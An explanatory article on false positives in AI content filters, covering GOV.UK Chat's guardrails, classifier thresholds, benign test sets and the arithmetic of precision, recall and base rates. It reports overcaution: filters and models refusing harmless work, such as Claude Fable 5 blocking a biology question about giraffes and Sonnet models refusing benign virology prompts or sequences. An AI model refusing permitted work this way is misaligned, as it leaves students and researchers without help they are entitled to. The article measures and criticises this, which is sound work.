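# Over-redaction and false positives in AI content filters

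## What content filters are and the two ways they err

A content filter is a component of an AI system, separate from the main model, that checks text going into the model or coming out of it and acts on what it flags. The main model is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in response to a user's request. Companies and governments use filters to block help with weapons or hacking, keep abusive language out of answers, and stop personal data and passwords from leaking. Developers also call these filters guardrails, safeguards or safety classifiers.

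A filter can miss material it was meant to catch (a false negative) or flag legitimate material (a false positive). Some filters block a whole text, while others redact it, masking or removing part of it and letting the rest through. A filter over-redacts when it masks or removes words that should have stayed.

### One request, from question to answer

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the British government's published guidance, is a convenient example because its builders have made much of its design public. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026).

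When someone asks GOV.UK Chat how to get a taxpayer reference number, the software searches the question for strings shaped like phone numbers, email addresses and bank card numbers before any language model sees it. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's (GDS) official record of the system from October 2025. Another input check, which GDS describes for its developers in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, uses a language model to pass or fail the question based on whether it is a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate answer. A question that gets through goes to the main model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, which sorts it by type and writes an answer from GOV.UK pages found by a search.

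Before the user sees that answer, another call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules on topics such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. If the answer breaks no rules, the call returns False and the answer is sent to the user. Otherwise, the call returns True with the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4". This is an output filter, a content filter that checks the model's answer during or after generation.

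GDS decided to add the output check in July 2024, and its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains why. Red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had produced problem cases that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. The team considered three designs. A separate model call for each rule would have been transparent and flexible, but slow and expensive. A specially trained model was expected to be accurate but needed a large set of examples. The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o with all the rules in one prompt. This design had tested well and was ready in time for the pilot, though there was some risk that such a complex prompt would fail. The team also chose to show users one general message that did not name the rule the answer had broken.

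In the record, GDS is unusually frank about errors. It gave "particular attention" to the false-positive rate, because wrongly blocked answers would restrict what the service could do. It accepted misses as tolerable because the pilot was closed, but the service is now open to the app's users generally.

An output check also takes time. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reported an average wait of 10.7 seconds for an answer. Users liked seeing the answer appear as the model wrote it, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails to allow that, presumably because they check the finished answer, and by then the user would already have read part of it.

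Besides blocking, a filter can cut an answer off midway, mask the offending words, or pass the request to a less capable model (a fallback).

### Harmful text and confidential text

GOV.UK Chat's checks do two different jobs. The jailbreak check is part of moderation, which tries to stop harmful or inappropriate content. The search for card numbers is a leak-prevention filter, meant to stop confidential material (personal data, passwords and keys, or copied text) from getting out. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Guardrails toolkit for developers, where moderation and jailbreak detection come under content safety and personal data detection comes under data protection.

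Moderation and leak prevention produce different mistakes. A moderation filter has to judge what a text means and how somebody could use it, so its false positives tend to be harmless questions on alarming subjects. A leak-prevention filter has to judge whether a particular string is confidential, and an email address looks the same whether it belongs to a private citizen or a public help desk. Over-redaction occurs mostly in leak-prevention filters because they can often mask the string and keep the rest of the text. GOV.UK Chat, however, rejects a user's whole question if it contains an email address.

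### From text to score to action

The simplest filters match patterns. A programmer specifies a pattern, and any string that fits it is a hit, so the score is in effect 0 or 1. GDS's record states that the software can "safely conclude" that a string of 16 digits is a card number, which is too confident. A developer posting as ajv009 (2026), in *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, tried a somewhat looser card pattern, for 13 to 20 digits, and reported 21 false positives, among them book numbers, product barcodes, timestamps and the opening digits of pi. Adding the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic rule that real card numbers satisfy, cut the 21 to 7, including the ISBN of *Atomic Habits*. About one random number in ten satisfies the rule and here a third did, so this hand-picked list shows which kinds of number cause false positives but not how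 often they do.

Patterns can also be too narrow. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two ways of recognising refusals among 50 hand-labelled model responses. A list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found 36% of the refusals and never mislabelled a response that complied. A trained guard model found 84% but mislabelled 12% of the responses that complied.

That guard model is a trained classifier. Engineers train a model, usually a small one, on examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The model then scores new text, often separately for each category of harm, and the filter acts when a score passes a set value called the threshold. In *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a worked example from the software company Mozilla.ai, a threat to break every bone in someone's body scores 0.953. This is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the filter blocks it. Lowering the threshold would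 block milder texts too.

Classifiers tend to misread harmless text that shares vocabulary with harmful text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes guard models that react to alarming terms regardless of context, and tests for this fault with benign prompts full of such terms. Filters sometimes flag text that doesn't even sound alarming. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the filter handed the question to a weaker model. This was not simply a classifier mistake, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

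The remaining common kind of filter is a general language model used as a judge. The developer writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model returns either a verdict, as in GOV.UK Chat's output check, or a confidence between 0 and 1. The sample settings in OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check* trigger the action at a confidence of 0.7. A judge can take context into account, and its rules are easy to change, but it can also reason incorrectly. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a benign sequence because it contained the codes B and Z, which the model treated as invalid although both are valid symbols for an ambiguous residue.

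A model used as a judge may also refuse to give a verdict. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones. Counting refusals as warnings made all those benign sequences false positives, while excluding refusals eliminated the false positives but also most of the correct detections. Across the models, this choice changed the measured share of toxins caught by an order of magnitude.

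### When the model itself refuses

Sonnet 5's reluctance came from the model. The same thing happens in systems with no filter, when the main model declines a harmless request because of its own training. This is called over-refusal. To the user, it looks just like a filter's false positive, because both produce an apology instead of an answer, and in either case the user will complain that "the AI refused".

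Suppliers' own labels add to the confusion between a filter's block and a model's refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when one of the company's separate safety classifiers blocks a request, the developer's software receives the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* summarizes this as "Claude declined to respond", which sounds like the model's own decision. Another field usually names the policy area that triggered the classifier, such as cyber or bio, and Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger these categories. This field helps developers who read it, but not people using an app that discards it.

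Researchers also use the word "over-refusal" loosely. *Efficient Safety Guardrails* uses it for a guard model's false positives, and *Safe responses matter* (2026) applies it to filters that check the input. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), it means the share of the main model's responses to 250 safe prompts from the XSTest test set that count as refusals. WildGuard, itself a guard model, identifies those refusals, so a filter's errors can affect the main model's measured refusal rate.

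The same confusion affects benchmark scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when a weaker model answered the questions the filter blocked. The score was 55.56% when each block counted as a failure, and neither number measures what Fable 5 knows about science. The gap depends heavily on the subject. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a test of the next version, counting tasks that needed the fallback model as failures lowered the SRE Bench score from 22.90% to 10.69% but changed the score on a legal research benchmark by only about one point.

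Outside testers often have to guess what stopped the model. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, by the biology software company LatchBio, used timing as a clue across 10,552 attempts at its tasks. Most blocks on biosecurity tasks came almost instantly, which pointed to the input classifier. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis, typically about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) into its output. The refusal rate also varied with the software wrapped around the model. On one benchmark, it was 49.3% with one wrapper and 16.8% with another.

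Whether a classifier or the main model refuses a request matters because the two need different fixes. In its own testing, Anthropic reduced its biology fallbacks by about 85% by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining the classifier. Those changes would not have helped if the main model had been refusing the requests.

### Counting the errors

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, advises developers to treat a guardrail as a yes-or-no classification of whether content is acceptable. Each decision then has one of four outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume a filter that checks 10,000 requests.

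| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful or confidential, here 100 of 10,000 items, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful or confidential items that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the filter flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful or confidential, here 90 of 288, or about 31%.

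So this filter allows 98% of legitimate requests, yet more than two thirds of the requests it flags are legitimate. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter flags, while precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones, so the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the harmful requests the filter catches. As harmful requests become rarer, precision falls even if the filter's error rates stay the same.

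Suppose the operator lowers the threshold to catch more harmful requests. Recall rises to 95% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The filter stops five more harmful requests but also 297 more legitimate ones, and precision falls to about 16%.

Operators do not always publish enough to fill in such a table. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in two pilots with about 26,500 questions and reported that its guardrails stopped all of them. The base rate was near 2% if each attempt was a single question. The count would not include attempts that nobody noticed. GDS did not report how many ordinary questions the guardrails stopped by mistake. It reported that the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope, but the other 12% could include questions too ambiguous to answer as well as wrongly blocked ones.

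Raising a filter's recall usually means flagging more legitimate text. The people this harms are seldom the ones who set the filter. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew the broad setting of its biology classifier would frustrate legitimate users, but it went ahead because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

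## Testing a filter on harmless material

A tester measures a filter's false-positive rate by running the filter on material it should let through and counting what it flags. The result depends heavily on the material. A useful test set includes plainly harmless items, harmless items close to the forbidden subject, and harmful items the filter should catch, and the tester reports a separate figure for each group.

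### What each group of items reveals

Plainly harmless items, which have no connection with the filter's subject, expose faults that nobody predicted. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 1,000 harmless prompts through the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, with every setting at its strictest. The prompts came from collections of photography requests, encyclopaedia-style questions, mathematics problems and Python code, and some used words like "kill" innocently. One platform's input filter blocked 1 prompt, another's blocked 6, and the third's blocked 131.

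Of those 131 prompts, 95 were mathematics questions, which a tester inventing trick questions would probably not have thought to include. Unit 42 does not say how many mathematics prompts were in the set, but if the four collections contributed equally, the filter blocked about 38% of the mathematics prompts. Another 25 were requests to review code, as was every prompt that the other two input filters blocked. The output filters blocked almost nothing harmless. The researchers finished testing before March 10, 2025, so their results are a better guide to how filters go wrong than to how the platforms perform now.

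Harmless items close to the forbidden subject test whether a filter considers context. The best-known collection is probably XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "killing" a computer process, which means stopping a program. Arbiter, the filter that paper introduces, wrongly flags 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, or 12 of 250. OR-Bench, another such collection, consists of harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones.

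These collections are designed to be hard, so a filter will usually do worse on them than in ordinary use. The filters in *PGuard* (2026) flagged an average of 6% to 15% of the prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, depending on the version, but only about 4% to 5% of harmless text queries from real traffic. But in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's guard model Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 everyday prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 from OR-Bench (2.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

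Harmful items belong in the test set because a filter that never flags anything has a perfect false-positive rate. On the same 1,805 prompts, Llama Guard made 33 wrong rejections, while GradSafe made three and JBShield one. But Llama Guard stopped more attacks, and *HE-Guardrail* attributes the other two filters' low counts to permissive rules.

### 120 exam questions for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a pseudonymous author tested Claude Fable 5's classifiers with a small set of questions divided along similar lines. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The author sent each question separately and asked for only the letter of the answer. A script recorded a block whenever the software returned a usage-policy error. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus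 4.8, received the same questions as a control.

| Subject | Author's grouping | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Plainly harmless | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | Plainly harmless | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | Plainly harmless | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Harmless but close | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless but close | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Harmless but close | 8 of 15 |
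| Virology | Blocks expected | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Blocks expected | 0 of 15 |
| Total | | 43 of 120 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the test software and the wording alone cannot explain the blocks. The blocked questions included one in biology about natural selection among giraffes and one in medicine about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, a muscle fuel, after hard exercise.

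The overall rate is 43/120, or 36%, but 120 questions leave a good deal of room for chance. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. With p = 43/120 and n = 120, the interval runs from about 28% to 45%.

The filter blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. This rules out a high false-positive rate on such questions, but it's compatible with a rate of several percent, which would be a serious nuisance in a busy service. If the filter blocked a share r of such questions, the chance of seeing no blocks in 45 would be (1 − r)^45, which falls to about 5% when r is near 3/45, or 7%.

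The paper stresses that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to guard. It blocked all 15 biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. With so few questions, this difference is weaker evidence than it looks. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, all four unblocked questions would still fall in the same subject by chance about one time in ten. There is much stronger evidence that the filter treated plainly harmless subjects differently from nearby ones, since it blocked 0 of 45 questions in the first group and 32 of 45 in the second.

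Because of that contrast, the overall rate of 36% depends on how many questions the author took from each subject, so it doesn't estimate the rate for real traffic. The same filter would have had a rate of under 4% on a set with 95 questions from the plainly harmless subjects and 5 from the nearby ones. We don't know what proportion of real users' questions are about biology, and users rarely phrase them like exam questions.

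The probe has other limits. The first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample. The author warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, and the company did retrain it that summer. Even the virology and computer security questions were ordinary exam questions, so the probe could not measure recall. The score of 0 of 15 in computer security might mean that the cyber classifier was more precise, or that it flagged working code but not questions about concepts. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing some requests that the classifier should block.

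### Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate

Once a test set includes harmful items, a tester can compare how much harm different filters catch. One filter may catch more simply because its supplier set its threshold to flag more of everything. Comparing recall at a fixed false-positive rate removes this advantage. The tester scores every item with each filter, then sets each filter's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless items, say 1%. With 1,000 harmless items, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest harmless score. The tester then compares the share of harmful items each filter flags.

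In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to finance, medicine and law, where technical language can hide a harmful purpose. One of their example prompts is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request may be a step towards misleading somebody about what the asset is worth. The researchers compared their own filter, ExpGuard, with seven older ones on 2,275 test prompts.

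| Filter | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| WildGuard | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 43.5% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard | 37.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 20.5% | 54.8% |

When the testers allowed the seven older filters to flag only 1% of the harmless prompts, six of them caught less than half of the harmful ones. When the limit was 5%, six of the seven caught more than half. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, had the largest proportional gain. At its default threshold, it flagged 0.1% of the harmless prompts and missed about 90% of the harmful ones, in large part because that threshold was poorly suited to this material.

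ExpGuard had an advantage on the specialist test because Choi and colleagues made its specialist training data by the same process as the test set. On five public test sets, its average recall for prompts at the 1% rate was 58.1%, still ahead of Llama Guard 3 at 48.2%. But when checking a model's answers, ExpGuard tied with WildGuard on the specialist test, where both caught 64.2%, and came slightly behind Llama Guard 3 on the public sets.

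The harmless questions in the specialist test may also be rather easy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them from Wikipedia articles, and people working in a bank or a hospital presumably ask messier ones. There are also few of them, since the legal part has only 540 prompts, including harmful ones. If about half are harmless, the 1% limit amounts to two or three prompts, and a single odd one could shift the threshold noticeably.

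A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on one collection can give a much higher rate on another. At its default threshold, WildGuard flagged 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 3.2% of the harmless ones in the specialist test and 41.2% of those in Aegis 2.0, a general safety collection. Someone choosing a filter for a law firm would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of the firm's own harmless documents and questions than from these published rates.

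### Whether refusing more harm costs harmless requests

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it block more harmless requests, but a better filter can block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. In earlier tests of 32 language models for OR-Bench, however, Justin Cui and colleagues found a strong correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts: 398 were requests for dangerous or dual-use information that a model should refuse to give a member of the public, and 144 were questions about ordinary biology or discussions of risky subjects at a safe level. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A panel of three smaller models judged whether each answer contained the requested information, unless the developer's software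 had already reported a refusal or a filter block.

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, while refusal rates on the dangerous ones ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Some models scored fairly high on both measures, such as xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which refused 77.3% of the dangerous prompts and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones. The only models that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts were Anthropic's, but they all answered fewer than 90% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts and answered the smallest share of the harmless ones, 76.3%.

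That average doesn't show how unevenly the refusals were distributed. Marshall and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6's wrong refusals clustered in subjects close to the boundary, such as virology and the history of biological weapons, which account for 60 of the 144 harmless prompts. If all the wrong refusals were in these subjects, the model refused more than half of those 60 prompts and none of the other 84. A cell biology student would notice no problem, but someone teaching a biosecurity course would find the model close to unusable.

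Retesting the same model gives better evidence on the trade-off than comparing different models, since developers differ in many ways besides caution. The team retested four models in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 15 percentage points fewer of the dangerous prompts than before, but barely improved on the harmless ones, which it was already answering.

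So a developer can make a permissive model considerably stricter about dangerous biology without much loss on ordinary biology. The study doesn't show whether refusals of dangerous prompts can be pushed above 90% with as little loss, because no model in it achieved that. The harmless prompts may also be too easy to reveal a small loss, since many models score near 100% on them.

Both studies measure whether a model ends up refusing, and neither tests a content filter separately. BioTIER's results combine the model's own refusals with filter blocks, because the team counts both as refusals. A filter probably changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's results between May and July. None of its refusals in May came from Google's API, the service through which developers reach the model, but almost all of them did in July.

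### Who decides that an item is harmless

Every rate so far depends on someone's decision that an item is harmless, and that decision is partly a matter of policy. The Defensive version of Aegis-Guard was trained to count borderline content labelled "needs caution" as unsafe, and the Permissive version to count it as safe. According to Choi and colleagues, the Defensive version flagged 35.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and the Permissive version 20.8%. But when both have the same false-positive rate, their recall in the table above is almost identical. The policy seems to have changed how readily the filter flags prompts, with little effect on how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones.

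Someone must then apply the policy to each item. For the ExpGuard collection, three language models from different companies labelled each item, and the team kept it only if at least two chose the same category. This removed 4.8% of the specialist prompts. Removing them gives cleaner labels, but filters probably also err on the prompts that careful judges disagree about, so the test is likely to overstate every filter's accuracy.

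Three experts, all bank employees and co-authors, then checked the financial part of the test. They marked a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal conduct or a way around the law. Their labels agreed closely with the models' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for prompts (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). However, they could see the models' labels while they worked, which may have biased them towards agreeing. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal parts.

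Even careful labels can look arbitrary to an outsider. The ExpGuard collection labels a request for a way to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds as harmful, though it notes that the practice isn't always illegal. It also includes an answer explaining how to profit from delays between currency markets, which one of the three models labelled as fraud and the other two labelled as harmless, so the majority label was harmless. A filter that treated the two alike would be marked wrong on one of them.

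Whether a block is a false positive sometimes depends on who is asking. BioTIER includes a question about isolating a virus from bat droppings among the prompts a model should refuse, but would let verified scientists have the answer. If a filter blocks a virologist's question, that is a false positive in the ordinary sense, even though the benchmark scores it as correct.

Testers of leak-prevention filters also need both texts with no personal details and harmless strings that resemble private data, such as a book number that looks like a card number or the public address of a help desk. Book numbers are easy to label, but names and job titles are harder because people disagree about what is private.

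It also matters what the supplier meant to block. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology, including a safety margin of questions that were very likely benign, so the block on the giraffe question was correct under that policy. It was still a false positive for the student who asked, and it was right to count it as one in the 120-question probe. Only a change of policy would have helped that student, because a classifier retrained to follow the same policy more accurately would still have blocked the question.

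The chemistry results look different. One blocked question was about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, which is basic thermodynamics. Anthropic's account of its launch policy mentions only biology, so this block looks like a real classifier mistake. A tester can separate such cases by labelling each item for whether it is harmless and whether the written policy covers it. Engineers should fix blocks on harmless items that the policy doesn't cover, while complaints about harmless items that it does cover should go to whoever wrote the policy.

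## Estimating precision in live traffic

Precision, the fraction of a filter's flags that are correct, depends heavily on the share of items that are harmful. Testers choose that share when they build a test set, often making it around half, but in live traffic it may be one request in thousands. An operator can estimate precision in live traffic by calculating it from test results and a guess at the base rate, or by having people read a sample of real traffic.

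### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The filter rightly flags a share rb of all requests and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b), so

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability that a request is harmful once the filter has flagged it.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has 99% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. No filter in the ExpGuard comparison performed this well. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or about 5,000. Precision is 99 out of about 5,100, or roughly 2%.

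Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 wrong flags per million requests and raises precision to about 17%. Achieving perfect recall instead would add only one correct flag per million requests and leave precision at about 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

This calculation depends on the base rate, which operators rarely know. If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the original filter's precision would be about 17%. A wrong guess about the base rate can therefore change the estimated precision as much as a tenfold reduction in false positives would.

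Confusing the false-positive rate with precision can also cost customers money. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request only if the block concerns biology, frontier language-model development or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks and that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories. But customers charged for blocked requests would learn more from the precision, which can be low even when the false-positive rate is low.

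### How small rates add up

The longer a conversation, the more likely a filter is to wrongly flag part of it. If the filter wrongly flags each message with probability f, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n messages is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a rate of 0.1%, that is 4.9% for a 50-message conversation. The same formula works for several filters in a row. If five filters each wrongly flag 2% of legitimate requests, together they flag 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

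Both results assume that the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The five filters would wrongly flag only 2% between them if they all made the same mistakes, and 10% if their mistakes never overlapped, so the independent case is close to the worst case. Filters trained on similar data probably share some mistakes, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.

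Errors also cluster within sessions. On its company blog, Hyrax (2026) describes a user who concluded that Fable 5's classifier was scoring the fixed text that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends with every request. That text included the names of the user's connected data sources, one of which contained the words "Global Burden of Disease". If the user's conclusion is right, every request they sent carried the same trigger, whatever they typed.

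When false positives cluster, they affect fewer people but disrupt each one more. If 1,000 people each send 50 messages, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 50 wrong flags. These could interrupt 50 people once each, or they could fall on every message one person sends and make the product useless to them.

### What a published flag rate means

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. A session counts if it has at least one flag, so the figure depends on session length. A filter that flagged one message in 20 would trigger in 5% of single-message sessions, while a filter that flagged one in 1,000 would trigger in about 5% of 50-message sessions.

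The figure counts right and wrong flags together, so fewer than 5% of sessions can have contained a wrong flag. But the share of flags that were wrong could be almost anything. A filter can't rightly flag more sessions than there are harmful ones, so its precision is at most the base rate divided by the flag rate. If one session in 10,000 was harmful and the filter flagged 5%, then at most 0.2% of the flagged sessions were harmful. Anthropic hasn't given a base rate that would let outsiders calculate this limit properly.

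An average over all sessions is also a poor guide for any particular user. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks in one general set of tests, mostly on science questions, and on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks.

Other companies and other documents use different measures, each of which can change while the filter stays the same.

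| Measure | What it counts | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | Sessions with at least one flag | Longer sessions |
| Share of requests | Individual flagged requests | One person retrying a blocked question |
| Share of traffic | Requests or tokens, depending on the publisher | A few very heavy users |
| Added refusals against a baseline | Refusals with the filter minus refusals without it | A main model that already refuses more by itself |

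Anthropic used the last of these for its Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of filters. It is a fair measure of the extra inconvenience to users, but it understates how often the filter flags requests, since the main model would have refused some of them anyway.

A safeguard that affects a tiny share of all traffic can still affect a large share of some organisations' traffic. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against work on competing language models. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their traffic. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objects that the 0.03% measures how often the safeguard fires, so it gives no reassurance about its mistakes.

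When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described the same 60% as a reduction in false positives. The two reductions are nearly equal if almost all the original flags were wrong. Suppose 2 of every 100 flags were right, and the new filter makes 40 flags and still catches those 2. Wrong flags fall from 98 to 38, or by 61%, and precision rises from 2% to 5%. But if 50 of the 100 flags were right, a filter that makes only 40 would miss at least 10 harmful requests that the old one caught.

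Precision also depends on what the publisher counts as a mistake. In its August 2026 post on biology, Anthropic first describes false positives as flags on "out-of-scope content" but later includes very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks on purpose. In its account of the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic defines false positives more broadly, as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", whether or not the policy intended the block. For example, a filter might block 100 requests, of which 2 are plainly harmful, 28 are dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), 50 are in the safety margin and 20 are outside the policy. Its precision is 2% if only the plainly harmful requests count as correct blocks, 30% if dual-use requests count as well, and 80% if every intended block counts.

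The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, without defining the word. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which is a nearly useless measure when harm is rare. In the example of one harmful request in 10,000, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, while the filter with 99% recall would be only 99.5% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall instead. To show why, they built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of toxic comments.

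### Sampling real traffic

An operator that can read its traffic doesn't need to guess the base rate. It can estimate precision and recall as follows.

1. Choose a period in which the filter did not change, and keep the text of both flagged and unflagged items.
2. Draw a random sample of the flagged items and ask reviewers to label each one. The share they label harmful is the estimate of precision.
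3. Score the unflagged items, preferably with a different classifier, and sort them into bins from least to most suspicious.
4. Draw a random sample from each bin, taking a larger share of the suspicious ones, and label those items too.
5. Multiply the harmful share in each bin by the number of items in the bin. The sum of these products is the estimated number of misses.
6. Divide the estimated number of rightly flagged items by that number plus the misses. This gives recall.
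7. Compute a confidence interval for both figures.

Precision is relatively easy to estimate. Suppose reviewers label 400 of the roughly 5,100 flagged requests in the first example and find that 8 are harmful. The estimated precision is 2%, with a Wilson interval of about 1% to 4%. That interval is narrow enough to show that nearly all the flags are wrong.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the misses are scattered among nearly a million unflagged requests. This example has only one miss, so reviewers who label 10,000 unflagged requests at random will almost certainly not find it. But finding no misses in 10,000 requests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.03%, or about 300 misses, in which case recall could be as low as 25%. To show that recall is above 90%, reviewers would need to label about 270,000 unflagged requests without finding a harmful one.

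Wei and colleagues calculate that it takes about 9,500 randomly chosen, labeled items to estimate a rate of one in 100 to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in 1,000, it takes about 96,000. Both samples need to contain about 96 harmful items, and finding that many takes more reading when harm is rarer.

Steps 3 to 5 reduce this work by sending reviewers where they're more likely to find something. The invented figures below are for a filter that left a million items unflagged.

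| Bin | Items | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |
| Least suspicious | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 290 misses. The zero in the bottom row is unreliable, however, because finding nothing in 1,000 items is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 2,700 misses in a bin of 900,000. Well-disguised attacks are likely to be in this bin, particularly if the operator sorts items by the filter's own scores, because an attack that fooled the filter will have a low score. Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample from every bin, then labelling more items from bins that are large or have mixed results. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample so that a bin whose sample contained nothing harmful still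 gets some of the later labels.

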